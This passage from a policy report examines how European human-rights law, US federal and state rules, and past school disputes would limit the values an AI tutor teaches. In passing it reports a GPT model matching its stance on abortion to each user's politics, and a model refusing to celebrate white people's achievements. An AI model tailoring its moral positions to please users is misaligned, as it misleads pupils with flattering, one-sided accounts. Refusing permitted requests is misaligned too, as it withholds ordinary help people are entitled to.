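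In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education, which Danish state schools taught as part of other subjects. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one. It held that states may set the curriculum and include material that touches on religion or philosophy, because otherwise parents could object to almost any school subject. But states must convey the material in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not aim to indoctrinate. The Danish lessons met this standard because they gave information and didn't urge any particular sexual behaviour. The dissenting judge, Alfred Verdross, accepted lessons on the biology of reproduction but thought that teaching about sexual practices, including contraception, could offend parents' convictions even when it was factually neutral.

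In *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), the court reached the opposite result by nine votes to eight. In 1997 Norway had merged its separate courses on Christianity and on other outlooks into one compulsory subject. Humanist parents wanted their children excused from all of it, but the schools offered only partial exemptions. The majority accepted that Christianity could take up more of the syllabus than other faiths, given its place in Norwegian history. But they objected that the law also made a Christian and moral upbringing one of the schools' aims, and that lessons could include prayers and hymns. They found the exemptions inadequate because parents had to follow the lesson plans closely, pick out the parts they objected to and give reasons, which could force them to reveal their beliefs. The eight dissenters thought the emphasis on Christianity reasonable and the exemptions adequate.

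In *Hasan and Eylem Zengin v. Turkey* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Turkey. A father from the Alevi religious minority had objected to his daughter's compulsory classes in religious culture and ethics. The textbooks mainly taught Sunni Islam and hardly covered the Alevi faith. Turkey excused Christian and Jewish pupils, and the Court saw this as a sign of the problem, because a course about religions in general would not need to excuse them. In 2014, the Court ruled against Turkey again on much the same grounds.

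### What a tutor would have to do to pass

The Convention binds states, so the test applies to a tutor that a ministry or state school offers as part of its teaching, but not to a commercial chatbot that a child opens at home. Buying the tutor from a company doesn't change this, since the Court held in *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment in a private school, that a state can't escape its duties by delegating them.

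The Court hasn't ruled on an AI tutor, but its reasoning gives fairly clear answers to the test questions. The tutor can explain the law and medical facts about abortion even if parents would rather it didn't, and it should set out the main moral positions fairly. A state that instructed it to persuade pupils of one of those positions would probably lose a legal challenge. The tutor can teach plainly that slavery was wrong. A parent who defended slavery would have no claim, because the Court held in *Campbell and Cosans v. United Kingdom* (1982) that convictions are protected only if they are worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity.

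A tutor that hid the killings when asked about Tiananmen Square would not be objective, but the test might not prevent this. The right behind the test belongs to parents whose convictions the teaching offends, and leaving out a fact may not offend any parent's convictions. Children have a separate right to education, but the Court hasn't turned it into a general guarantee of accurate lessons.

A tutor would have to give each pupil a balanced account. One that matched its position on abortion to the user's politics, as GPT did in Timoneda's audit, could look balanced across a mixed class while each child heard only the side that she or her parents already favoured.

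A state would also be responsible for more than its own instructions. In *Kjeldsen* the Court distinguished the law from its misuse by a particular school or teacher, and told the authorities to take great care that carelessness or preaching didn't override parents' convictions. A slanted system prompt is closer to the law because it reaches every pupil at once, while an unintended slant from the training data is more like a careless teacher. A ministry would therefore take care by sampling a tutor's answers before buying it and after each update.

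Exemptions would be harder to arrange for an AI tutor than they were in Norway, because parents there had lesson plans to study and would have none for a tutor's answers. A settings page where parents tick the topics they object to would again make them disclose their beliefs, and to a company as well as a school. A safer design would let any family decline the tutor's help on moral and religious subjects without giving a reason, and offer the child another way to do the work.

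Lawsuits are a slow remedy. Norway introduced its subject in 1997 and lost the case over it in 2007. Over ten years, a developer would replace the model behind a tutor many times.

### Whether the test favours one set of values

Parents who think that children should receive a faith before they examine it have reason to feel that the test is biased against them. Requiring teaching to be "critical" favours one side, because it presupposes that pupils benefit from weighing what they hear. The results fit this complaint. Religious parents lost in *Kjeldsen* and in *Dojan v. Germany* (2011), where Baptist families had kept their children away from sex education and the Court declared the case inadmissible. Humanists won in *Folgerø*. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), the Court ruled unanimously that Lithuania had violated an author's freedom of expression by having her book of fairy tales, which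 included same-sex couples, labelled as harmful to children under 14.

Other results don't fit so well. The winning father in *Zengin* wanted respect for a religion, and in *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011) the Court let Italy keep crucifixes in state classrooms despite a secular family's objections. In *Folgerø*, one more vote for Norway would have let it keep its Christian emphasis too. The judges give states considerable freedom to favor majority traditions as long as schools don't press them on children.

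The test does favour some values, including open inquiry, tolerance and the equal dignity of persons. A later section discusses the philosophical question of whether parents should be able to keep a child away from these. But as a limit on governments, the test is far less demanding than a mandate to promote values. It leaves a pupil free to end up devout or secular, for or against abortion, and restrains a state that would like to decide this for her. It also constrains the government of the day, whereas a list of values does not if that same government interprets it.

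The burden on families who reject those values depends on how easily they can leave the school. In *Kjeldsen*, the Court pointed out that Danish parents could use heavily subsidised private schools or teach their children at home. German parents have no right to home education, and the Court accepted this in *Konrad v. Germany* (2006). Declining an AI tutor is a much smaller step than leaving a school, provided the school still teaches the same material another way.

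## The United States: neutrality rules, curriculum laws and free speech

No act of Congress sets values for AI tutors. American governments instead affect what a tutor teaches through the terms on which they buy AI, state limits on what schools may teach, and anti-discrimination rules for AI companies. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, restrains governments much more when they regulate private products than when they buy tutors for their own schools.

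### What the federal government asks of the AI it buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 in July 2025. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only large language models whose developers follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
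- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The exception at the end matters because a vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, which makes that part of the order closer to a disclosure rule than a ban. A vendor with an openly slanted prompt would still have to explain how its model was a neutral tool.

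In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, turned the principles into contract terms in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to get four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; user guides; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

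An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the system prompt, the filters, and tests that compare answers to paired political questions. It can ask resellers what they have changed in someone else's model. It can also ask what a developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Taken literally, that includes US state governments, such as California's, as well as foreign governments, such as China's.

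The contract must make these terms a condition of payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it. Unlike the Chinese standard, the memorandum sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to sample a model's answers, so two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions.

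### A neutrality rule that names one ideology

The order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and lists systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism" among DEI's concepts. It names no conservative counterpart. A student might ask whether slavery helps to explain the wealth gap between black and white Americans today. Scholars who think it does often use the concept of systemic racism, which others dispute. The order's general wording forbids a slant either way, but a cautious developer would guard more carefully against the one the president has named.

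A defender could answer that the order names DEI because of real failures, and that legislators often name the abuse that prompted them to act. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. But a model that invents black Vikings already breaks the truth-seeking principle, so the order could have forbidden such images without singling out an ideology. Vought's memorandum restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the contract language more even-handed than the order. A later section discusses whether a model can be neutral at all.

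A model that followed the principles would answer the three test questions fairly well. Truth-seeking requires a truthful account of the killings in Beijing, and neutrality keeps the model from taking a side on abortion. Nothing in the order suggests that a model should treat the wrongness of slavery as a partisan judgment.

### Why the order does not bind school districts

The order applies to federal agencies, meaning executive and military departments, independent establishments and wholly government-owned corporations. It does not cover school districts, which belong to state or local government. Federal education statutes also make it hard for a president to extend the order's rules to schools. Under the General Education Provisions Act, federal programmes give officials no control over a school's curriculum or choice of instructional materials. The EU's treaties place a similar limit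 on EU institutions.

The Defense Department runs schools for the children of military families, and the Bureau of Indian Education operates some schools directly. These schools are a small exception, because the order would seem to apply if either agency bought a tutor for its pupils.

The federal government has also tried to influence lessons through funding. In January 2025, another executive order directed agencies to plan how to withhold money from schools that teach "discriminatory equity ideology". The Education Department then issued a letter threatening schools' funding over race-conscious programmes and teaching. A federal judge in Maryland struck down the letter that August because the department had skipped required procedures.

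Federal purchasing may still affect schools indirectly. If a developer trains one model for all its customers, schools will also get any changes it made to win federal contracts. The developer could instead put those changes in a system prompt used only for federal customers, which would leave the schools' version unchanged.

### Idaho's copy and California's counterweight

Idaho came close to adopting the two principles for state government. StateScoop's *Idaho lawmakers consider banning pro-DEI chatbots inside state government* reports that House Bill 687 would have barred state agencies from using a language model that didn't follow them, even a free one. The bill also listed dozens of unwelcome concepts, including "social justice", "patriarchy", "disparate impact" and "settler colonialism", plus any related formulation. A vendor would find it hard to be neutral about these concepts when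 it can see from the list which side the state dislikes.

Ben Fuhriman, a Republican who voted for the bill, doubted that it would work and asked how an agency would know whether a model complied. The sponsor, John Shirts, had no clear answer, but said that the bill would let the state cancel a contract if it later found DEI in a product. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, warned that a model under pressure to show both sides might give conspiracy theories about the Moon landing the same weight as the facts. The Mountain States Policy Center, a free-market think tank, objected to the bill's vague standards in *Can government mandate “unbiased AI”?* and expected the bill to reduce competition among vendors.

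The House passed the bill by 56 votes to 11 on 2 March 2026, but it did not become law. The Senate referred it to its State Affairs Committee the next day, which is the last action recorded in the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 687* (2026).

California is using its purchasing power differently. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 30 March 2026 that, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), treats public procurement as a way to shape the AI market. The order calls for contractors to certify their safeguards against bias and unlawful discrimination. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* warns that companies may find it hard to do this without adopting practices that federal officials regard as ideological bias. The two orders don't flatly contradict each other, since California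 asks about safeguards and doesn't dictate answers. But a vendor selling to both governments would have to describe the same training to one buyer concerned about discrimination and another concerned about ideological bias.

### State limits on teaching

States have much more power over what schools teach than the federal government does. Since 2021, many have restricted teaching about race, sex and gender. Legislators wrote these laws with teachers, books and visiting speakers in mind, not AI, so whether a law covers an AI tutor depends on its exact wording.

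Florida's law is the most obviously relevant to AI tutors. Section 1001.42 of its statutes bars "classroom instruction by school personnel or third parties on sexual orientation or gender identity" from prekindergarten to grade 8, except in some required health lessons. A company that supplies an AI tutor to a school is plausibly a third party. In 2025 Texas passed a broader law that bars school districts from letting a third party provide such instruction in any grade.

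Under Oklahoma's 2021 law, no "teacher, administrator or other employee" of a school district may "require or make part of a course" any of eight concepts, such as the idea that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. A chatbot is not an employee, but a teacher who assigns one may be making its answers part of the course.

In 2022 Oklahoma's State Board of Education downgraded the accreditation of Tulsa's schools after a teacher complained about an online course on implicit bias. The course was for staff, not pupils, and an outside company had made it. So a district that buys an AI tutor can't assume that the vendor will take the blame.

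| State law | What it does | An unscripted answer from a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2021 | Forbids schools to compel pupils to affirm certain ideas about race and sex | Probably safe, since an answer doesn't compel anyone to agree |
| Oklahoma, 2021 | Forbids staff to make eight concepts part of a course | Depends on whether a teacher answers for a tutor that she assigned |
| Texas, 2021 | Requires teachers who discuss controversial current issues to do so objectively and without political bias | Not covered directly, though a district could put the same duty in a contract |
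| Florida, 2022, extended in 2023 | Bars instruction by staff or third parties on sexual orientation or gender identity up to grade 8 | Most exposed, if an answer counts as instruction |

No court has decided any of the questions in the last column. The hardest is what counts as instruction. A twelve-year-old in Florida who is reading about the Supreme Court might ask her tutor what *Obergefell v. Hodges* decided. A truthful answer is that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. In 2024 Florida settled a lawsuit over its law and accepted that the ban covers instruction, not passing references or ordinary classroom discussion. Under those terms, the tutor's one-sentence answer about a court case looks like a reference.

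If she then asks five more questions, and the tutor explains the arguments and sets her a quiz, the exchange looks much more like a lesson. A human teacher would notice when an aside became a lesson, but an AI tutor would need a rule for it. The company would also find it harder to excuse the exchange as a passing remark, because it sells the product as instruction.

A cautious district will probably not wait for a court to rule. It can ask the vendor to block the whole subject. The tutor would then also refuse to say what *Obergefell* decided, or to help a child who mentions her two mothers in an essay. The law doesn't require this, but a district risks a penalty if the tutor says too much and almost never if it doesn't answer.

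None of the four laws in the table stops a tutor from saying that slavery was wrong. Oklahoma's law poses a risk if a pupil then asks whether white Americans today share responsibility for it. A tutor that set out the arguments would probably be safer than one that said yes, although the phrase "make part of a course" could be read to prohibit even a balanced account. Abortion isn't on these lists of concepts, but Texas's duty of objectivity would apply to a teacher who raised it.

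State curriculum laws can also promote values. Florida requires high-school government classes to spend at least 45 minutes on the victims of communism, including those of Mao Zedong. A tutor that follows that curriculum has a reason to bring up Chinese political repression, which a tutor in China would have to avoid.

### The new laws on AI in schools

The laws that states passed in 2026 specifically for AI in schools mostly do not regulate viewpoint. Oklahoma's SB 1734 covers oversight and parents' right to opt out. Idaho passed its act in the same session that the neutrality bill stalled. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Procurement and technology requirements* (2026), every generative AI tool a district buys must comply with privacy law. Vendors must disclose whether a product uses generative AI and give assurances about data protection, "algorithmic transparency" and responsible use.

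The Idaho act also lets the state education department publish a list of approved tools. Such a list could exclude a product as effectively as a Chinese whitelist does. The procurement section neither sets a political criterion for choosing tools nor expressly forbids one. Parents who wanted to know why a tutor was missing from the list would depend on the department for an explanation.

### The Colorado case

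Colorado tried to regulate the companies themselves with Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about education, jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unequal treatment and unlawful unequal effects on a group. They also had to disclose the risks and what they had done about them.

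For tutors, the law's scope was much like that of the EU's high-risk category. It could cover software that recommended pupils for an advanced class, but normally not a homework helper that only discussed history.

Polis signed the law with reservations, and legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on 9 April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the law violated the company's freedom of speech, was vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied equal protection.

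The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the department argued that companies could avoid unequal effects only by treating people differently by race or sex, and that an exemption for efforts to increase diversity permitted open discrimination (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

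On 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily ordered Colorado not to enforce the law. Colorado had agreed to the halt, and the judge did not decide any constitutional question. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, a law firm's summary, describes this as a court blocking the law, which is easy to misread. Under the order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and the state can't penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers replacement legislation.

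On 14 May Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the earlier law before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, note that the new law drops the earlier duties about discrimination and doesn't mention the word. If an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's education, the school or company using it must give notice. If the decision goes against that person, the school or company must also explain the system's role within 30 days, correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. In this report's terms the new law is a rights limit, and it doesn't regulate how a tutor presents history.

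Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. By mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* showed no ruling on any of the constitutional claims.

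### The compelled-speech argument

xAI's free-speech claim matters beyond Colorado, because it would apply to any law that told a private developer which values to build into a model. It has five steps:

1. A developer chooses training data, example answers, instructions and filters, and these choices express its values, as an editor's choices do.
2. The First Amendment forbids a government to make a speaker change its message.
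3. Colorado's law would make xAI change Grok, for instance by reweighting its training data or adding filters, to prevent unequal outcomes between groups.
4. These changes would promote Colorado's own view of fairness, since the law exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".
5. A law like this is valid only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and Colorado could instead rely on existing discrimination laws or test the models itself.

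Colorado has not yet answered these points in court, but earlier cases suggest what it could say.

It could first deny that building a model is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression, which helps xAI. But the Court did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the choices to an AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

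The way models acquire their values supports both sides of the argument over whether a model's stance is its company's message. xAI made a clear editorial choice when it instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well supported. But Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers can shift a model's stance on immigration even when nobody intended it, and it is harder to call a stance the company's message if nobody at the company chose it.

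The complaint also calls Grok free of ideology while describing its design as "viewpoint-driven". This inconsistency is awkward for xAI but doesn't defeat its free speech claim, because a newspaper with a policy of impartiality is still a speaker. xAI can also fall back on the user's right to receive information, which doesn't depend on the developer's intentions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to read foreign propaganda, whatever rights its authors had. A family that pays for an AI tutor at home could make the same argument against a state that censored the tutor.

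Colorado's best reply is that its law regulated decisions about people rather than opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring doesn't become a speech law because it requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. The duty in Colorado's law likewise depended on someone using AI for hiring, lending or admissions. xAI objects that the law covered any content used as a basis for such a decision, even interview questions, and that a developer can't easily build a separate model for each use.

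This objection has some force for a general-purpose model, but much less for software built to rank applicants. I expect a court would be more receptive if a state had tried to control how a tutor explains slavery, because the state would then be targeting the words themselves.

The exemption for diversity is weaker evidence of compulsion than xAI suggests. It allowed companies to widen their pool of applicants but did not require Grok to endorse the practice. Still, critics can charge that a state favours a viewpoint when its law penalises some unequal effects and exempts others. Colorado removed this problem when it replaced the law.

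The remaining requirements are mostly duties to disclose, which xAI has so far had less success challenging. Cooper and colleagues report that a federal court refused to suspend California's law on disclosing training data, and that xAI has appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge also refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm. That ruling is therefore little guide to whether the free-speech argument would succeed.

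If courts accept even part of the argument, an American version of China's Article 4 would almost certainly be unconstitutional, and so would a law that applied the two federal principles to every chatbot on the market. The federal order says the federal government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work.

### When the state is the customer

The administration that joined xAI's lawsuit also sets ideological terms for the AI it buys. These positions are legally consistent because American courts distinguish between a government controlling other people's speech and deciding its own. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court said that a public university is speaking when it determines the content of its teaching, and that a government may also control the content when it "enlists private entities to convey its own message". A state that hires a company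 to teach its ninth-grade history course is doing something close to this.

A state that contracts for an AI tutor can require it to follow the state's curriculum, spend more time on the Constitution than on Marx, and decline to discuss abortion. The developer can't claim that these terms compel its speech, because it is free to turn down the contract. It would not have that choice if the state imposed the same terms on every tutor sold to families.

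Even as a customer, a state faces limits on what it can demand. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that fought AIDS with federal money to adopt a policy against prostitution. The government could decide the message of its own programme, but could not make the groups profess its view as their own. By the same reasoning, a state could specify the answers its school tutor gives, but could not require the developer to change its consumer chatbot for everyone as a condition of the contract.

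Pupils have some protection too. In 2017 a federal judge found that Arizona officials had ended Mexican American studies in Tucson's schools out of racial animus, and ruled that this violated students' constitutional rights even though the state has power over its curriculum. The next section covers cases that limit the state's power to make pupils profess a belief or to override parents' religious objections.

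It is also unclear whether an unscripted answer would count as the state's speech. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Supreme Court held that flags raised by private groups outside Boston's city hall were not the city's speech, because the city had done little to control them. A district that bought a general chatbot and left its settings alone would be in a similar position. A district that wrote the system prompt, supplied the course files and tested the answers could more credibly claim those answers as its own speech.

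Judges already disagree about libraries, a simpler case than AI tutors. In 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that a public library's users can't challenge the removal of books by claiming a right to receive information. Only seven of its seventeen judges also called the library's choice of books government speech. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Iowa had rejected the government speech argument for school libraries. An AI tutor can both teach lessons the state has planned and let pupils search for information as they would in a library, so a state may have more freedom to script the lessons than to block the searches.

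## Earlier conflicts over moral education in schools

Long before AI tutors existed, parents, churches and governments fought over which values public schools should teach. Some fights ended when schools dropped the disputed lesson. Others led to exemptions for families who objected, rules for teachers, or a compulsory course intended to treat every outlook fairly. Most of these settlements relied on a book or timetable that both sides could inspect, which an AI tutor often lacks.

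### Removing the Bible from the school day

In the 1840s, Philadelphia's public schools held daily readings from the King James Bible, a Protestant translation. The city's Catholic bishop, Francis Kenrick, asked the school board in 1842 to let Catholic children read a Catholic translation and stay out of Protestant religious exercises. The board let parents have their children excused and let pupils use another translation if it had no notes, which ruled out the usual Catholic edition. Nativists, who opposed Catholic immigration, spread the story that Catholics wanted the Bible out of the schools altogether. Riots in May and July 1844 killed at least 20 people, and mobs burned down two Catholic churches.

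The exemption hadn't ended the conflict, and some cities later tried removing the readings. Cincinnati's school board did so in 1869, and Ohio's highest court upheld its decision. Pennsylvania kept the readings, and by the 1950s its law required schools to read at least ten Bible verses every morning, without comment. A Unitarian family from Abington, near Philadelphia, the Schempps, sued, and the legislature responded by letting parents excuse their children with a written note. Edward Schempp chose not to, because he feared that teachers and classmates would see his children as "odd balls".

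In *Abington School District v. Schempp* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that daily Bible readings in public schools were a religious exercise and that states may not hold such exercises in their schools, even if pupils can leave the room. Schools could still teach the Bible as literature or history. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought believers could reasonably see a ban on such exercises as government support for secularism.

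Removal was practical because spelling and arithmetic don't depend on a morning reading. A history course can't drop slavery in the same way.

### No forced profession of belief

Jehovah's Witnesses regard saluting a flag as idolatry. In 1940 the US Supreme Court let a Pennsylvania school district expel two Witness children who refused to salute, and West Virginia then made the salute compulsory statewide. Its schools expelled children who refused and treated them as unlawfully absent, so their parents risked fines and jail.

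The Court reversed itself in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official can "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion". The ruling itself was narrower. A state couldn't make a pupil declare a belief, but it could still teach history and civics in ways that encourage patriotism. Jackson relied on freedom of speech rather than freedom of religion, so the ruling also protects a pupil whose objection is political.

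*Barnette* gave nothing to parents who objected to what their children had to hear or read.

### Exemptions refused, then granted

In 1983 the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of readers for grades 1 to 8 meant to teach critical reading. Some fundamentalist Christian parents objected to stories that involved magic, telepathy, evolution, other religions and a boy who cooks. A more balanced series would not have satisfied them. Vicki Frost, the mother who led the protest, testified that her family could not accept other religious views as equal to its own.

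Before *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987) went to court, some schools let children whose families had religious objections to the assigned reading books use others, but the school board ended this. A trial judge ordered the schools to let the children learn reading at home, but the Sixth Circuit overturned his order. Its main opinion held that reading a story doesn't require a child to affirm or deny any belief. Judge Danny Boggs agreed with the result but thought the burden on the families' religion was real.

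For decades, schools could rely on this distinction between exposing children to an idea and making them profess it. A dispute in Montgomery County, Maryland, has weakened it considerably. In the 2022–2023 school year, the district added five storybooks with gay or transgender characters to English lessons for children aged about 5 to 11. In one, a prince marries a knight. The district at first told parents when teachers would use the books and let children leave the room. In March 2023 it stopped allowing this, saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes and that the children who stayed might feel stigmatised. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents were among those who sued.

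They won by six votes to three in the US Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The majority's argument had four steps:

1. Parents have a right to direct their children's religious upbringing, and a school burdens it with lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. This test comes from a 1972 case about Amish families.
2. The storybooks did more than mention same-sex marriage. They presented it as something to celebrate, to young children who tend to accept what a teacher tells them.
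3. The district had given teachers suggested answers. If a pupil said that a character born a girl couldn't be a boy, the teacher could reply, "That comment is hurtful."
4. The district let pupils out of other lessons, including sex education, so it could hardly show that refusing exemptions here was necessary.

The district may keep the books, but while the lawsuit continues, it must tell these parents in advance whenever a teacher will use one of the books or "any other similar book", and let their children miss the lesson.

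The courts disagreed about what the parents had to prove. According to SCOTUSblog, the appeals court had called the facts "threadbare" because nobody had shown what teachers did with the books in class. The Supreme Court judged the lessons by the district's instructions and assumed that teachers would follow them.

One could reconcile *Mahmoud* with *Mozert*, since the Tennessee readers contained many viewpoints and came with no scripted rebukes. But the justices also said that calling a lesson "exposure" doesn't settle whether it burdens religion, which removes much of *Mozert*'s support. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, saw a threat to "the very essence of public education", The Dispatch reports. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor, pluralism, and public education*, the legal scholar Asma Uddin reads the ruling as a protection for families in a diverse society, not a licence to erase gay and transgender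 people from schools. The order supports her reading. But a district that finds the notices too much work may stop using the books, even for children whose families never objected.

### Rules for the teacher: the Beutelsbach Consensus

West German educators settled a political conflict over civics lessons without exempting anyone. In the 1970s, according to the handout *Beutelsbacher Konsens*, many on the left saw the lessons as a way to change society fundamentally, while conservatives wanted them to support the existing order. The two sides fought hardest over new teaching guidelines in Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia. In autumn 1976 Siegfried Schiele, who ran Baden-Württemberg's agency for civic education, invited leading figures from both sides to the village of Beutelsbach. He asked a colleague, Hans-Georg Wehling, to write down what they could agree on.

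Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, gives the three principles in English. In short:

- **No overwhelming.** A teacher may not catch pupils off guard to give them desirable opinions and so keep them from "forming an independent judgment".
- **Controversy.** The teacher must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
- **Pupils' interests.** Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

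Wehling published the principles in 1977 under a title that ended in a question mark, because he was only proposing a consensus. He wrote that the aim was a minimal consensus (Berufsbildung NRW, *Beutelsbacher Konsens*). The participants agreed on how a teacher may treat a pupil, but never on what civics was for. Socialists and conservatives could both accept the agreement because each feared the other's teachers. The principles have since become standard in German civics teaching, and teachers in the former East Germany adopted them after reunification.

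The three principles of Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus on political education have two weaknesses. The third principle encouraged pupils to pursue their own interests but left out other people's, so later versions add a shared responsibility for society. The second requires teachers to present controversial topics as controversial, but it doesn't specify who decides which topics those are. In 2018 the far-right party AfD set up websites where pupils and parents could report teachers for political bias, and it cited the consensus in support. But the first principle forbids only indoctrination, so teachers may still express opinions, and the consensus doesn't require them to be neutral about democracy or human dignity.

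Reinhardt thinks a teacher should decide whether to voice an opinion based on the class. If the pupils already disagree, the teacher only needs to moderate, or to enforce ground rules when tempers rise. If they all agree, she should bring in the missing views. If they are bored, she may provoke them with an opinion, her own or someone else's, as long as she explains the tactic afterwards.

### Quebec's compulsory pluralist course

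Quebec's public schools used to offer separate Catholic and Protestant instruction. In 2008 the province replaced both with a compulsory course, Ethics and Religious Culture, which covered several religions and had pupils discuss ethical questions. Teachers had to be impartial and could not promote or attack any belief.

In *S.L. v. Commission scolaire des Chênes* (2012), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected an appeal by two Catholic parents who wanted their children exempted from a course that presented all religions side by side. The parents argued that the course taught relativism, the view that no religion is truer than another, and so interfered with their duty to pass on their faith. Justice Marie Deschamps, writing for seven of the judges, accepted that "absolute neutrality does not exist" but held that a state is neutral enough if it neither favours nor hinders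 any belief. She also held that parents had to provide facts to prove interference, and that teaching children about several religions without requiring them to join one did not interfere with the parents' duty.

Justice Louis LeBel, joined by one colleague, was less sure about the course. The parents had sued soon after it began, and their children had never taken it. The evidence included one textbook and an official programme, several hundred pages of general aims, diagrams and recommendations. LeBel could not tell from these what teachers would say, or whether the course would teach openness or was designed "to get religion out of children's heads". He ruled against the parents for lack of proof but left open a later challenge. In *Mahmoud*, the US Supreme Court also had little evidence from classrooms but ruled for the parents, partly because Montgomery County had written down much more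 of what teachers should say.

In the second case, a Jesuit boys' school wanted to teach its own version of the course, but the minister insisted that it teach even Catholicism from a neutral standpoint. In *Loyola High School v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada found that this restricted religious freedom more than the course's aims required. The majority let the school explain Catholicism as Catholics understand it, but held that the minister could still require it to teach the ethics of other religions neutrally. The majority reasoned that pupils might otherwise learn to respect other faiths only where those faiths agreed with Catholic teaching.

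The course survived both cases and then lost its political support. Catholic parents had found it too relativist, and secularists thought it gave religion too much space. El-Mabrouk (2023), writing for a group that campaigns for secularism, complained of the "pre-eminent place" it gave to religious practices and dogmas. In October 2021, the government announced a replacement, Culture and Citizenship in Quebec. In its press release, *Culture et citoyenneté québécoise remplacera l'ancien programme Éthique et culture religieuse* (CNW Telbec, 2021), it promised dialogue and critical thinking, but also listed values for pupils to share, including equality and state secularism, and said that every nation has a duty to promote its own culture. The new course became compulsory in autumn 2024, as scheduled in the Ministère de l'Éducation's *Culture et citoyenneté québécoise* (2023).

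*The Relevancy of Religious Literacy in Social Studies Curricula* (Chan, Hirsch and Tiflati, 2024) describes a shift in Quebec from understanding diverse perspectives towards building a common public culture. The province moved somewhat from pluralism towards a promotion mandate through ordinary democratic means. A court ruling that a pluralist course is lawful doesn't secure political support for it.

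### Hong Kong: withdrawal, then imposition

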